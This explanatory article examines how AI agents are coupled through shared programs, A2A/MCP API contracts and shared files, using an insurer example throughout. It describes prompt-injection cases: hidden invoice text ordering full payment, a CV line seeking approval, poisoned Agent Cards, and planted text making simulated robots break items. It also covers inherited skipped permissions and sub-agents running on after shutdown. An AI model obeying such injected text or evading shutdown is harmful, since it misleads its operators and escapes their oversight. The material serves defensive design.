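# Coupling between AI agents: direct integration, API calls and shared context

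## What it means for AI agents to be coupled

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and observes the result. Organisations often run several agents on related tasks, and those agents affect one another. Coupling is the degree to which one agent's behaviour, changes or failures affect another agent.

Agents are linked in roughly three ways. In direct integration, a builder puts them into one program, where they share a prompt or a working state. With API (application programming interface) calls, the builder keeps them separate and lets one send requests to the other through a published interface. With shared context, the agents are linked only through material that both read and write, such as a folder of documents or a log. The choice affects how easily a builder can change one agent without disturbing the other, how far a mistake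 spreads, and whether anyone ever decided that one agent should direct the other.

### Agents, context windows and links

The loop distinguishes an agent from a model answering a single question. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, does not count a system without the loop as an agent. It describes a model that does the planning, a layer of software called the harness that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back, and further software that supplies tools and memory. Two agents can run from the same specification and still be distinct, because each running instance has its own context.

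"Context" here means the text that a language model can take into account when it produces its next output. This text, called the context window, includes the model's instructions, the conversation so far, the results of tool calls and any documents that the harness has loaded. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025), an overview of how systems collect and select such text, repeats a comparison by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which the model is like a computer's processor and the context window is like its working memory, fast but small. A file on a disk has no effect on the output until software copies part of it into the window.

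Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Loosely-Structured Software*. They argue that an agent's effective program at each step is whatever selection of instructions, plans, memories and tool descriptions the system has just put into the context window. This leaves out what the model learned in training, so it is more a way of describing agents than a finding about them. But it does imply a form of coupling in which one agent changes what another does, without changing its code, by writing to a file that the other will later load.

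Reid and colleagues use "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another. Their examples are a structured API call, a message in ordinary language, and a file system that both agents read and write. They say the choice of channel changes the engineering details but not the core idea. This definition is reasonable for their purpose of working out which organisation can govern which agents. It is too coarse for asking who may give orders to whom, because it treats a payment instruction and a stray note as the same kind of link.

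An invented example helps distinguish the two. An insurer runs an intake agent and a payment agent, and it owns both and can change either. The intake agent reads claim forms, photographs and repair invoices, and works out which policy applies and what the repair cost. The payment agent checks the claim against the policy and releases the money. The intake agent misreads an invoice for €840 as one for €8,400. Whether the insurer loses the difference depends on what information reaches the payment agent and what its builders designed it to do with that information.

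### What software engineers meant by coupling

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small indexing program, which takes lines of text and lists every rotation of every line in alphabetical order. The conventional design made each processing step a module, and the modules all read the stored lines directly from memory. In the other design, a single module held the lines, and the rest obtained characters only by calling its functions. Parnas then considered decisions that a programmer might later want to reverse, such as packing four characters into each machine word. Reversing that decision meant altering every module in the conventional design but only one in the other.

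He called the principle information hiding. Each module hides some design decision from the other modules, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how it works inside. He supported the principle by reasoning about likely changes to a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he took no measurements. He also noted that the two versions of the program might be identical once assembled into running code, even though they differed in how much work it took people to understand and change them.

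In *Structured design*, Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) named this kind of dependence coupling. They argued that a connection couples two modules more strongly if it is complicated or obscure, or if it reaches into a module's internals instead of using its normal interface. They also ranked connections by what they pass, with data creating the weakest coupling and control creating stronger coupling. Data is what the receiving module works on, while control is a switch or flag that changes how that module runs. In their example, one module calls another to get the next command from a terminal, and passes a flag that determines whether the command comes back parsed or unparsed. They removed the flag by splitting the second module in two.

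In the insurer's case, the repair cost is data, and a field marked "skip the fraud check" would be control. Modules must exchange data to form a system, but Stevens and colleagues thought that explicit control was in principle dispensable, because the arrival of the necessary data can be enough to start a module. One agent can therefore control when another runs just by sending it data. For example, a payment agent that starts work whenever a claim file is complete receives no order from anyone, but the intake agent still determines when it runs.

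A hybrid, in which one module rewrites another's code, was at the top of their ranking. The first module edits the code as data, and the second runs it as control. Agents built on language models are often coupled in a similar way. The intake agent's description of a claim enters the payment agent's context window next to the payment agent's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current models predict text from everything in a prompt, without enforcing a security boundary between instructions and data.

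Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. An attacker could target the insurer with a repair invoice that says "pre-approved, pay in full" in white letters on a white background. Developers can make the attack harder by training models to prioritize genuine instructions or by marking untrusted passages as data. David C doubts that either will ever prevent it completely.

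So the 1974 ranking still applies to agents, but data and control are harder to tell apart. In an ordinary program, an engineer can usually read the code and see whether a value is data or control. With agents, the engineer can only decide what a piece of text is supposed to be, and its effect depends on how the receiving model responds on that run. It is therefore safest to define a control channel by intention, as a link through which the designer means one party to decide what another does next. Text can still steer an agent without passing through such a channel.

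Stevens and colleagues also warned that a shared data area couples each module that uses it to all the others, even when their functions are unrelated. They counted N × M × (M − 1) paths along which an error or a change can spread when M modules share N items. Three modules that share 25 variables have 150 such paths, and four agents that share a claim file with 40 fields would have 480. These are possible paths, not actual errors, and free text does not come in countable items. For agents, the formula is therefore mainly useful for showing that doubling the number of agents more than quadruples the paths.

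More recent writers treat coupling as relative to a particular change. Hohpe (2024), in *The Many Facets of Coupling*, calls two systems coupled with respect to a change if making it in one affects the other, so the same pair can be loosely coupled in one respect and tightly in another. The insurer might move the payment agent to a different server without affecting the intake agent. But if the intake agent starts recording repair costs before tax, and the payment agent assumes that tax is included, the payments will be wrong even though every field has the right name and format. Hohpe calls this a semantic dependency and notes that tools that convert formats are poor at fixing it. He also thinks the right amount of coupling depends on how much control one has over both ends. An insurer that owns both agents can accept more coupling than one whose payment agent belongs to a bank.

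### Marking control and data separately

Some design languages let a builder specify control flow and data flow separately. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from Oracle in which a builder defines agents and workflows once and then runs them in several different frameworks. A workflow is a graph with two kinds of edge. Control-flow edges specify which node may run after which, and data-flow edges specify which output of one node fills which input of another. According to the paper, the format separates the two because branches and loops are difficult to express with data flow alone.

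Adding a human reviewer to the insurer's system shows why. After intake, a branching node sends small claims straight to the payment agent and large ones to the reviewer, whose node then leads to the payment agent. The payment agent gets the amount for a small claim from the intake agent and the amount for a large one from the reviewer, so two data edges end at the same input. Agent Spec uses the value from whichever node ran most recently. Control edges are stricter, because each branch can lead to only one next node, which keeps the order of execution unambiguous. The data edges alone don't show which claims a person reviews before payment.

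Builders may also leave out the data edges. All inputs and outputs then go into a shared space of variables, and each node reads the variables whose names match its inputs. Amini and colleagues point out that any such design can be redrawn with explicit edges, but some designs with explicit edges have no equivalent that relies on names alone.

Information can also travel without an edge, because the conversation, meaning the messages that the nodes and agents have produced so far, passes implicitly to every component. Oracle's *Agent Spec specification (version 26.1.0)* warns builders not to rely on sub-agents to isolate information, since a sub-agent that calls a remote model may forward the entire conversation to it. In the insurer's workflow, the diagram might show a single number going from intake to payment while the payment agent has access to everything the intake agent wrote about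 the customer. An edge records only how the builder wants the parts to fit together, so labelling text as data does not stop a model from acting on an instruction inside it.

### Three tests for three styles

Three questions are usually enough to tell the styles of link apart: how much the builder of each agent must know about the other agent, whether the sender addresses a receiver, and whether the receiver is meant to do what it is told.

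| Style | What each builder must know about the other agent | Is there an addressed receiver? | Does the design expect obedience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct integration | A good deal: prompts, state, order of steps | Usually, through the program itself | Usually |
| API call | The published requests and replies | Yes | Yes, within the terms of the interface |
| Shared context | Where the material is and roughly how to read it | No | No |

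Under direct integration, the insurer's two agents run in one program, and the payment agent continues from the intake agent's full transcript and working state. With an API call, the intake agent sends the payment agent's service a payment request containing a policy number, a payee and an amount, and the service accepts or refuses it. With shared context, the intake agent leaves notes in the claim file for whoever may need them, and the payment agent reads the file days later.

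A sender can specify who receives a message in more than two ways. *From Procedures, Objects, Actors, Components, Services, to Agents* (Briot, 2021) traces how programs have done this over the decades. Objects in a program name one receiver explicitly. Agents can also address a message to a role, such as "whoever handles payments", and it reaches everyone who fills that role at the time. In a shared space, such as a claim file, the sender addresses nobody, and the data goes to whichever process looks for that kind of content.

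The agent languages that Briot describes labelled each message with its purpose, such as "inform", "deny" or "recruit", so a receiver deciding whether to obey could tell a report from a request before reading the content. A sentence in a claim file has no such label, so "This customer should be paid quickly" could be the intake agent's opinion, a quotation from the customer's letter, or a manager's order.

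The scheme mixes two questions. Direct integration and API calls differ in degree, according to how much each side assumes about the other, which was Parnas's concern. Shared context differs from both because either nobody has declared it as a link or nobody intends it to convey commands. The three therefore don't form a scale from tight to loose. A shared file can be as tight a connection as any. In Parnas's conventional design, the modules shared an area of memory, and every one of them depended on its exact layout. An API call need not carry a consequential instruction, as when the payment agent only looks up a policy number.

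One system can also contain all three styles. An Agent Spec workflow can hold several agents in one graph, include nodes that call outside services, and pass the same conversation to everything in it. It therefore makes more sense to classify the links than the systems, and a single link may need two descriptions. If the insurer's agents run in one program with one transcript, the program's instruction to start the payment step is control, while the intake agent's earlier output in that transcript is shared context.

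Undeclared coupling may be the more common kind in ordinary companies. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of industry representatives and report that, as of mid-2026, few organisations deliberately build systems of connected agents. Coding tools are an exception, since they start worker agents for parts of a task. Otherwise, different employees' agents may interact through documents, calendars and codebases. These findings come from a limited set of conversations, and the market is changing fast. But if they are roughly right, many of the links between agents were not designed by anyone and will not appear on any diagram.

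### How other schemes divide the ground

The division into direct integration, API calls and shared context is a working distinction, not an established standard, and others have divided the subject differently. *Context Engineering 2.0* comes close to it, with three patterns for passing context between agents: putting the earlier context into the next agent's prompt, exchanging structured messages in a fixed format, and leaving information in a shared memory for agents to check later. These patterns describe how the text gets from one agent to the next, but not whether the next agent has to act on it. The paper describes all three for agents inside one system. It treats sharing between independent systems separately, because each may have its own format and logic, and lists a well-defined API as one remedy.

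*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, offers a notation for drawing systems of agents, people and ordinary software. It uses different styles of line for information, communication, and coordination through a change in the environment. Communication here requires that one agent intends to inform another, while coordination can happen without that intent, as when a predator follows an animal's tracks. Coordination through the environment is the same idea as shared context, and it belongs to a longer tradition of research on creatures and programs that coordinate through traces in a common medium.

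The match is only partial. In the Fraunhofer notation, the line for information can also mean delegating a task, and the line for communication can also mean assigning one. An intake agent could therefore get the same arrow whether it reports a claim or orders a payment, and the diagram would not show the distinction between data and control that Agent Spec makes. The category of coordination is also wider than shared context. Besides animal tracks, Darius and colleagues give the example of traffic lights at a crossing. A traffic light works through the environment and addresses no particular driver, but the people who installed it expect drivers to stop. The insurer could build the equivalent, a "hold all payments" flag in the claim file that the payment agent must check before it pays. By the tests above, that flag is a control channel, although it sits in the same file as the intake agent's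 notes.

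## Direct integration of agents in one program, prompt or state

The forms of direct integration below run roughly from loosest, where one agent starts another and gets back only a short report, to tightest, where one model's internal calculations go straight into another model. Tighter forms give the receiving agent more information or deliver it faster, but they make it harder to change one agent without disturbing the other.

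### Sub-agents in one program

Many coding tools, including Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, use an orchestrator, an agent that assigns parts of a task to other agents and combines their results. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code's main agent writes a message describing a side task, and the program starts a sub-agent with a fresh context window. The sub-agent receives neither the earlier conversation nor the files that the main agent has read. It returns only its final report, which keeps search results and logs out of the main agent's context window.

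Most sub-agents still load the project's standing instructions, start in the main agent's working directory and, by default, inherit its model and tools. A developer who edits the standing instructions for one agent therefore changes what nearly all of them read. Two built-in research sub-agents skip the instructions to save time and money, so a rule such as "ignore this folder" doesn't reach them unless someone repeats it in the task message. Sub-agents may also edit the same files, unless the developer gives each one its own copy of the code.

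Even a short report from a sub-agent can pass on instructions aimed at the main agent from a web page the sub-agent read. Claude Code therefore scans each report for text that imitates the program's own messages and marks that text so the main agent is less likely to mistake it for a real message. The scan doesn't delete anything or judge whether the text is malicious.

### Handing over the conversation

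In a handoff, the second agent takes over the task instead of reporting back to the first. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this when a specialist should write the next reply, such as when a triage agent passes a customer to a refund agent. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the new agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the builder adds a filter to hide part of it. Docker's *Handoff Tool* describes handoffs that work only between agents in the same configuration file, which usually means one team controls both.

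The transcript includes the first agent's tool calls as well as its messages, which can mislead the second agent about which tools it has. UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a filter that removes these calls. Changing the first agent can also cause problems for the second. If the first agent gets a new tool, the second reads records of a tool it may not be able to use. If the first agent writes shorter answers, the second may lose details it relied on but nobody had listed as an input. Neither change causes an error message, because the builder never specified what the transcript had to contain.

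Claude Code also has a hybrid called a fork, a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation but returns only its final result. Anthropic suggests using one when a fresh sub-agent would need too much background to be useful.

### A state object that every agent edits

Some systems give their agents a common data structure to read and update. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) describes one of these in detail, a planning system for teams of household robots called LLaMAR. LLaMAR has a Planner that splits an instruction into subtasks, an Actor that chooses each robot's next action, and a Verifier that decides which subtasks are complete. Each is a call to a language model, and all three read the same task description, observations, subtask list and memory.

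The subtask list is a control channel because the designers intend it to determine what the robots do next. The memory is closer to shared context because it records what the robots have noticed but contains no instructions. Both are still text in the same prompt.

A fault in one module can therefore look like ordinary input to the others. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that the Verifier can wrongly mark a subtask as complete. If it does, the robots may leave that subtask undone. If a builder changes how the Planner words its subtasks, the Actor and Verifier both get different input. Parnas's conventional design had the same weakness, but a wrong memory layout would probably have made that program fail visibly. A language model will nearly always produce some output from badly worded text, so the fault is harder to notice.

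### One model call that plays several agents

LLaMAR's Actor is even more tightly integrated. It puts every robot's observations into one prompt, and a single call to the model returns an action for each robot. This helps with coordination, because the model can send one robot to the fridge and another to fetch the bread. Adding a robot, or listing the robots in a different order, therefore changes the prompt that determines all their actions.

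It is debatable whether these are several agents. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, repeat a concern among established researchers that many so-called multi-agent systems built on language models may lack genuine autonomy. If each agent must have its own context, as Reid and colleagues assume, a shared call is one agent operating several robots. The label matters in practice because someone who sees separate robots on a diagram might expect a problem with one not to affect the others.

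### Models that exchange caches

In the tightest form, the agents don't exchange text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens matter and the values to draw information from them. Software stores both in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to calculate them again. The cache is in effect a record of how one particular model has processed a text.

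*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which agents pass on their caches and only the last agent writes text. A model normally converts the output of its final layer into a token, then takes that token as input. LatentMAS instead multiplies the output by a matrix that converts it into a form the model can take as input, and repeats this for up to 80 steps. The matrix comes from the model's existing weights, so nothing needs training. After these steps, the program places the agent's cache, layer by layer, in front of the next agent's cache.

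This approach is attractive because the final layer's output, a list of *d* numbers, can hold much more than one token. Under an assumption about how models represent concepts, Zou and colleagues prove that text needs on the order of *d* × *m* / log *V* tokens to express *m* of these steps without loss, where *V* is the vocabulary size. For a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, they put the ratio at about 377 tokens per step. This result concerns capacity and doesn't show that agents have that much useful information to pass on.

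The measured gains are smaller but still considerable. On nine benchmarks, using open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than single models and agents that exchanged text. It produced 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and ran about four times as fast. The accuracy gains were uneven, and on one set of easy science questions the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with LatentMAS (98.8%) than with text (99.1%). *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) also notes that LatentMAS agents both reason and communicate without text, and that both changes contributed to the gain in the original tests. The reported gains therefore probably overstate the benefit of exchanging caches alone.

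LatentMAS passes caches between agents with the same architecture. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects different models by training a separate network, called a fuser, for the link between them. The fuser combines the sender's cache with the receiver's and adds the result to the receiver's cache, with a gate at each layer that can block the addition. On four question-answering benchmarks, this method was about 2.5 times as fast as having the sender write out an analysis for the receiver, and its average accuracy was roughly 3% to 5% higher.

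Replacing a model can break these links. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that models must share an architecture to exchange caches directly, because otherwise the numbers in one cache don't fit the other model's layers. Fusers avoid that restriction, but each works in only one direction between one pair of models. Five models that all exchange caches would need 20 fusers, and replacing one model would mean retraining eight of them. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method that takes a weighted average of the two caches and needs no training. It requires caches of the same dimensions, and its tests used only models from the Qwen3 family.

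People also can't read a cache as they would a transcript. A preliminary experiment by Fu and colleagues shows why this could matter. A model answered 58.4% of questions correctly when it read only the question. When it first read worked examples and the software then deleted their part of the cache, it answered 62.3% correctly, so the cache for the question still carried some influence from the deleted examples. If this holds more generally, deleting a private or malicious passage from a cache may not remove its effect.

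Researchers have started to work on the security of these exchanges. *LCGuard* (2026) proposes altering caches before agents share them, to make private information harder to recover. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to protect a cache's integrity in transit between agents. Neither would help if the cache accurately represents a mistake the sender made. Zou and colleagues call their transfer "lossless", meaning that the receiver gets everything the sender worked out, including any mistakes.

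### Cognition's argument for sharing everything

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a well-known argument for close integration in June 2025. In *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an agent building a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between pipes. The agent gives the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

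Yan doubts that giving both sub-agents a copy of the original request would be enough. In real use, a request often emerges from a long conversation, and the main agent may have consulted files before dividing the work. Any detail in the conversation or files could affect what a subtask means. His first principle is therefore to share full traces (complete records of what the agents have read and done) instead of individual messages.

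Even then, sub-agents working at the same time can't see each other's work, so the bird and the background might come out in different visual styles. Nobody specified a style, so each sub-agent had to pick one. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. He concludes that builders should by default use a single agent that does everything in sequence, with another model to condense the history if it gets too long.

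The argument is based on an invented example and Cognition's experience, without measurements. It depends more on its second principle than its first, because two agents with identical histories can still make incompatible choices next. The example therefore mainly supports having one decision-maker.

Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still advised against letting several agents write in parallel, but reported that Cognition had found some multi-agent designs that worked. In these, one agent makes the changes and others contribute advice or criticism. For example, a review agent checks the code that Devin writes and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, about 58% of them severe.

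The review agent worked best when it shared no context with the agent that wrote the code. Yan suggests two reasons. A reviewer without the original instructions has to work backwards from the code, so it may question something the coding agent accepted because the user asked for it. Models also tend to make worse decisions as their context gets longer, and the reviewer's context starts out short. Devin then uses its knowledge of what the user wants to decide which reported bugs to fix.

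In another of Cognition's designs, a cheaper model asks a stronger one for help with difficult steps, and giving the stronger model a copy of the full context was a reasonable solution. These findings suggest that an agent needs the history to continue or advise on the work, but may do better without it when looking for mistakes. Cognition sells these products and didn't publish a numerical comparison of reviewers with and without shared context, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

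A study by Barrak, cited by Reid and colleagues, gives some independent reason to worry about mistakes passing down a chain of agents. When a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence, a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Full traces could help because they contain the evidence a later agent would need to spot a mistake, but they could also make the problem worse by repeating the mistaken conclusion and the reasoning behind it.

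### Shared and separate calls when one robot is compromised

Nagaraja and colleagues tested a harsher version of this problem, in which an attacker causes the mistake. They ran LLaMAR in a simulated kitchen with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. Two or three robots had 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The researchers planted text in one robot's observations to get a mug and an egg broken, and left its teammates' observations clean. They counted a teammate as contaminated if it took at least one of the harmful actions.

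In the default design, one shared call produced the actions for all the robots. In the alternative, each robot had its own call, which contained only that robot's observations. In both designs, the robots shared the task description, memory, subtask list, Planner and Verifier. Each design had five runs.

| Calls to the model | Robot with planted text | Contaminated teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, two robots | Alice (listed first) | Bob in 5 of 5 runs |
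| Shared, two robots | Bob (listed second) | Alice in 0 of 5 |
| Shared, three robots | Alice (listed first) | Bob in 3 of 5, Charlie in 3 of 5 |
| Shared, three robots | Charlie (listed last) | Alice and Bob in 0 of 5 |
| Shared, two robots, repeated later | Alice | Bob in 3 of 5 |
| Separate, two robots | Alice | Bob in 0 of 5 |
| Separate, three robots | Alice | Bob and Charlie in 0 of 5 |

In the direct comparison, 3 of 5 runs (60%) were contaminated when the shared condition was repeated, against 0 of 5 when the two robots had separate calls. This difference is weak evidence by itself because there were so few runs. If the type of call made no difference, all three contaminated runs would fall in the shared group about one time in twelve. Including the earlier runs of the shared condition makes the result 8 of 10 against 0 of 5, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.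 The effect is therefore probably real in this set-up, but its size is very uncertain.

Separate calls stopped the spread because the planted text was no longer in the observations the model read when it chose Bob's actions. In three of the five runs, some of the text still reached Bob indirectly, as harmful subtasks that the shared Planner derived from it and that appeared in Bob's prompt. Bob kept to the original task description, which was also in the prompt and contradicted the subtasks.

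Alice still failed, because Alice's own call contained the planted text. With a shared call, the model gave most of the harmful work to Bob, who averaged 3.4 harmful actions to Alice's 0.8. With separate calls, Alice averaged 4.4 and Bob none, and the robots achieved half of the attacker's goals, down from 90%. When the researchers planted text in both robots' observations, Bob acted on it in all five runs even with separate calls. Separating the calls kept text planted in one robot's observations from affecting the other, but didn't make either robot more resistant to text in its own.

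The effect of the order is harder to explain. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest that when Bob is the target, the model has chosen Alice's action before it reaches the planted text. This seems doubtful, because a model normally reads the whole prompt before it produces any output, and the prompt contained both robots' observations. A simpler explanation may be that the model tends to assign extra jobs to robots later in the list, since it gave most of the harmful work to Bob even when both robots had planted text. Their advice to list the least trusted agent last fits the results, but it might not work for a model that assigns jobs differently.

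The shared memory remained a weak point. The researchers tried eleven versions of the text that failed to make Bob take a harmful action, then found one that got past the separate calls. In five runs, it entered the shared memory every time and influenced Bob's stated reasons four times. It led to a harmful action once, after Bob had finished the assigned task. They didn't test separate memories, which would presumably block this route but would also stop the robots from learning from each other's observations.

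### Inherited permissions and abandoned sub-agents

Agents that share a program often share authority as well. Claude Code's sub-agents inherit the main agent's tools and permissions unless the developer restricts them. Some settings override restrictions on permissions. For example, if the user lets the main agent skip permission prompts, its sub-agents skip them too, regardless of their own configuration. A sub-agent that only needs to search files may then be able to delete them.

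The obvious safeguard is to give each sub-agent only the tools its task requires, which Claude Code allows. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at every delegation and checking it again before each privileged action, since someone may withdraw a permission during a long task. Claude Code also has a rule that no message from another agent counts as the user's approval. This partly addresses the confused deputy problem, in which an agent gets a more privileged one to act for it.

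Reid and colleagues describe a different problem, in which someone shuts down an agent that has already delegated work and its sub-agents keep running with nobody watching them. This is easy to overlook when sub-agents run in the background, as they do by default in recent versions of Claude Code. The main safeguard is recursive shutdown, in which the program passes the stop signal to every sub-agent and then to any sub-agents they have started.

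A stop signal can fail to arrive, so Reid and colleagues also propose time limits that end a sub-agent automatically, and caps on how many sub-agents can run at once and how many resources they can use. Claude Code lets developers limit the number of turns for each sub-agent, and it has a fixed limit of five levels of sub-agents. The limit on levels is a weak cap by itself, because five levels would hold 363 sub-agents if every agent started three others.

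A stopped agent also has to stay stopped. In Claude Code, a sub-agent that the main agent stopped restarts if it receives a message. But if the user stopped it, messages from other agents can't restart it until the user resumes it.

### The insurer's claim in one program

Suppose the insurer's handoff passes the intake agent's full transcript to the payment agent. The intake agent again reads the €840 invoice as €8,400. It explains its reading, writes a summary of the claim and stores 8,400 in the program's working state. The payment agent then checks the claim against the policy and finds nothing wrong, because the policy covers repairs up to €10,000.

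The payment agent could have caught the mistake, because the transcript contains the invoice. But the wrong figure appears there three times, and the payment agent was instructed to check the policy, not to reread the invoice. If the intake agent had been a sub-agent that returned only a summary, the correct figure would not have reached the payment agent. If the two agents had exchanged caches, the insurer's staff could not have read what was handed over.

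Cognition's experience with code review suggests adding a third agent that sees the invoice but not the intake agent's work. This agent reads the amount, and a few lines of ordinary code compare it with the intake agent's figure and hold the payment if the two differ. The third agent should preferably use a different model from the intake agent, since two runs of the same model may misread the same smudged digit.

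The extra agent is less useful against an invoice with hidden instructions to pay in full, because it has to read the same invoice. This resembles the condition in which both robots had planted text. The insurer can limit the damage by having the code accept only a number from this agent. It also needs to keep the raw invoice away from the payment agent by passing on a few specified fields instead of the full transcript.

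The intake agent doesn't need the payment tool, so the insurer should remove it from the tools the agent inherits. The insurer also has to plan how to stop a payment. An employee might notice the wrong amount and shut down the orchestrator while the payment agent is still running in the background. Recursive shutdown should stop the payment agent too. In case it doesn't, the payment tool can check immediately before releasing the money that the claim is still open.

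## API calls under a stable contract

Direct integration suits agents that one team can change together. Suppose the insurer outsources payments to a bank, which now runs the payment agent. The insurer can no longer read that agent's prompt or inspect its state. An API contract now links the two agents. It is a published, versioned description of the requests the bank's service accepts and the replies it gives.

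Either company can change its own agent as long as the messages still satisfy the contract. The main weakness is that a message can satisfy the contract and still be wrong.

### The protocols and their current versions

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for calls between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for an agent's calls to tools and data. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that uses A2A to order ingredients from suppliers' agents and MCP to read the restaurant's inventory. In the insurer's case, the intake agent would use A2A to ask the bank's agent for a payment, and the bank's agent would use MCP to call the tool that moves the money.

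Google released A2A in April 2025. In August 2026 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). A2A's current version, 1.0, became final on 12 March 2026 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026), and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still listed 1.0.0 in November. MCP names its versions by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. The target date for the next is 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

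*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols and concludes that no universally accepted standard has emerged.

### One payment request, step by step

Suppose the intake agent has assessed a claim at €840 and needs the bank to pay the repair shop. Its software first fetches the bank's Agent Card, a file that describes the payment agent and is stored at a fixed location on the bank's web domain. Under the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the card lists the addresses that accept requests, the protocol version at each address, any optional features, and how a caller can prove its identity. The software uses the first listed address whose format it supports.

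The card also describes the agent's skills, but only through names, tags, ordinary sentences and examples, so choosing an agent by its skills takes judgement, which builders may leave to a language model. MCP is stricter because each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable list of its input fields, their types and which ones are required.

Ghumare describes one attack that copies a trusted card and changes only the address, and another that hides instructions for the client's model in the card's descriptions. A digital signature on the card exposes tampering, but it doesn't show that the signer deserves trust. For payments, the insurer would do better to set the bank's address and signing key in advance than to let an agent search for a bank.

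To authenticate itself, the insurer's software sends credentials with every request. The insurer gets these from the bank outside the A2A protocol, and the bank's server must check them each time. The server must also decide whether the insurer is allowed to perform the requested action, but A2A leaves those rules to the bank.

The intake agent's software can now send its message. The message has an ID, a role that shows whether the client or the server sent it, and one or more parts. A part can be text, a file, a link or structured data. For a payment, the obvious choice is structured data with the policy number, payee, amount and currency.

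The bank's server usually answers by creating a task, which moves through a fixed set of states. The task starts as submitted, then becomes working, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Two more states pause it. If the bank's agent needs the repair shop's account number, it marks the task "input required", and the intake agent answers with the same task ID. If someone must approve the payment, it marks the task "authorization required". A ninth state means that the task's state is unknown. By default, the intake agent's call doesn't return until the task ends or pauses. For slow tasks, the intake agent can ask for an immediate reply and check back later, keep a connection open for updates, or give the bank an address for notifications.

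While the task is in progress, the bank's agent calls its payment tool through MCP. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July version, explains that every request now carries its protocol version and a description of the client. The request's header also includes the tool's name, so a gateway can block a call to the payment tool without reading the rest of the request. If the tool needs confirmation, it returns a list of questions, and the client repeats the call with the answers.

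The bank's agent returns its result, such as a receipt, as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. A2A discourages sending results as messages, because a client that loses its connection may miss some of them. If a request fails, the reply contains a named error, which is different for an unsupported version than for a message to a finished task. If the insurer asks about a task that belongs to another customer, it should get the same error as for a task that doesn't exist, so that it can't learn which tasks exist.

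A lost reply is harder to handle. Suppose the bank pays but the connection drops before the receipt arrives. If the intake agent sends its request again, the bank could pay twice. A2A lets the receiving agent use message IDs to detect duplicates but doesn't require it to. The intake agent can't rely on cancelling the request either, because A2A doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. The two companies therefore need their own rule, such as one payment per claim number unless a person approves another.

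### Changing one side without breaking the other

A2A applies Parnas's information hiding between companies by treating the remote agent as opaque. The insurer sees the card, the task and its states, but not the bank's model, memory, tools or plans. The bank can therefore rewrite its prompts, or replace one payment agent with three, without the insurer having to change anything.

The contract sometimes has to change, so its versions are numbered. An A2A client sends the protocol version with each request, and the server must either follow that version or return an error. If the version number is missing, the server assumes 0.3, the version before 1.0. The bank can serve both versions at once, so it can upgrade in spring and let the insurer follow in autumn.

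The move to 1.0 showed why this overlap is necessary. It renamed the task states and removed the label for the type of each message part, so software written for 0.3 couldn't read the new messages. The JavaScript toolkit for 1.0 came out on 22 July, four months after the specification was final. MuleSoft's connector followed on 3 August and was a breaking change for its users.

Ghumare adds that migrating agents most often failed because they mixed a quick reply with updates about a task. The rules didn't allow this, but servers on 0.3 accepted it. Servers on 1.0 reject it, and the error appears only when the agent runs. Builders had come to depend on behavior that the contract never promised, a form of coupling that reading the contract wouldn't reveal.

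MCP has also made breaking changes. The July version removed the opening handshake and the session ID, so any copy of a server can now handle any request. A tool that needs to remember something between calls can give the model an explicit reference, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Model Context Protocol reports that this works better than hidden session state, because the model can see the reference and pass it between tools. The reference also makes a dependence on earlier calls visible as a field. The project has promised to keep deprecated features working for at least twelve months, and since November it has planned two releases a year.

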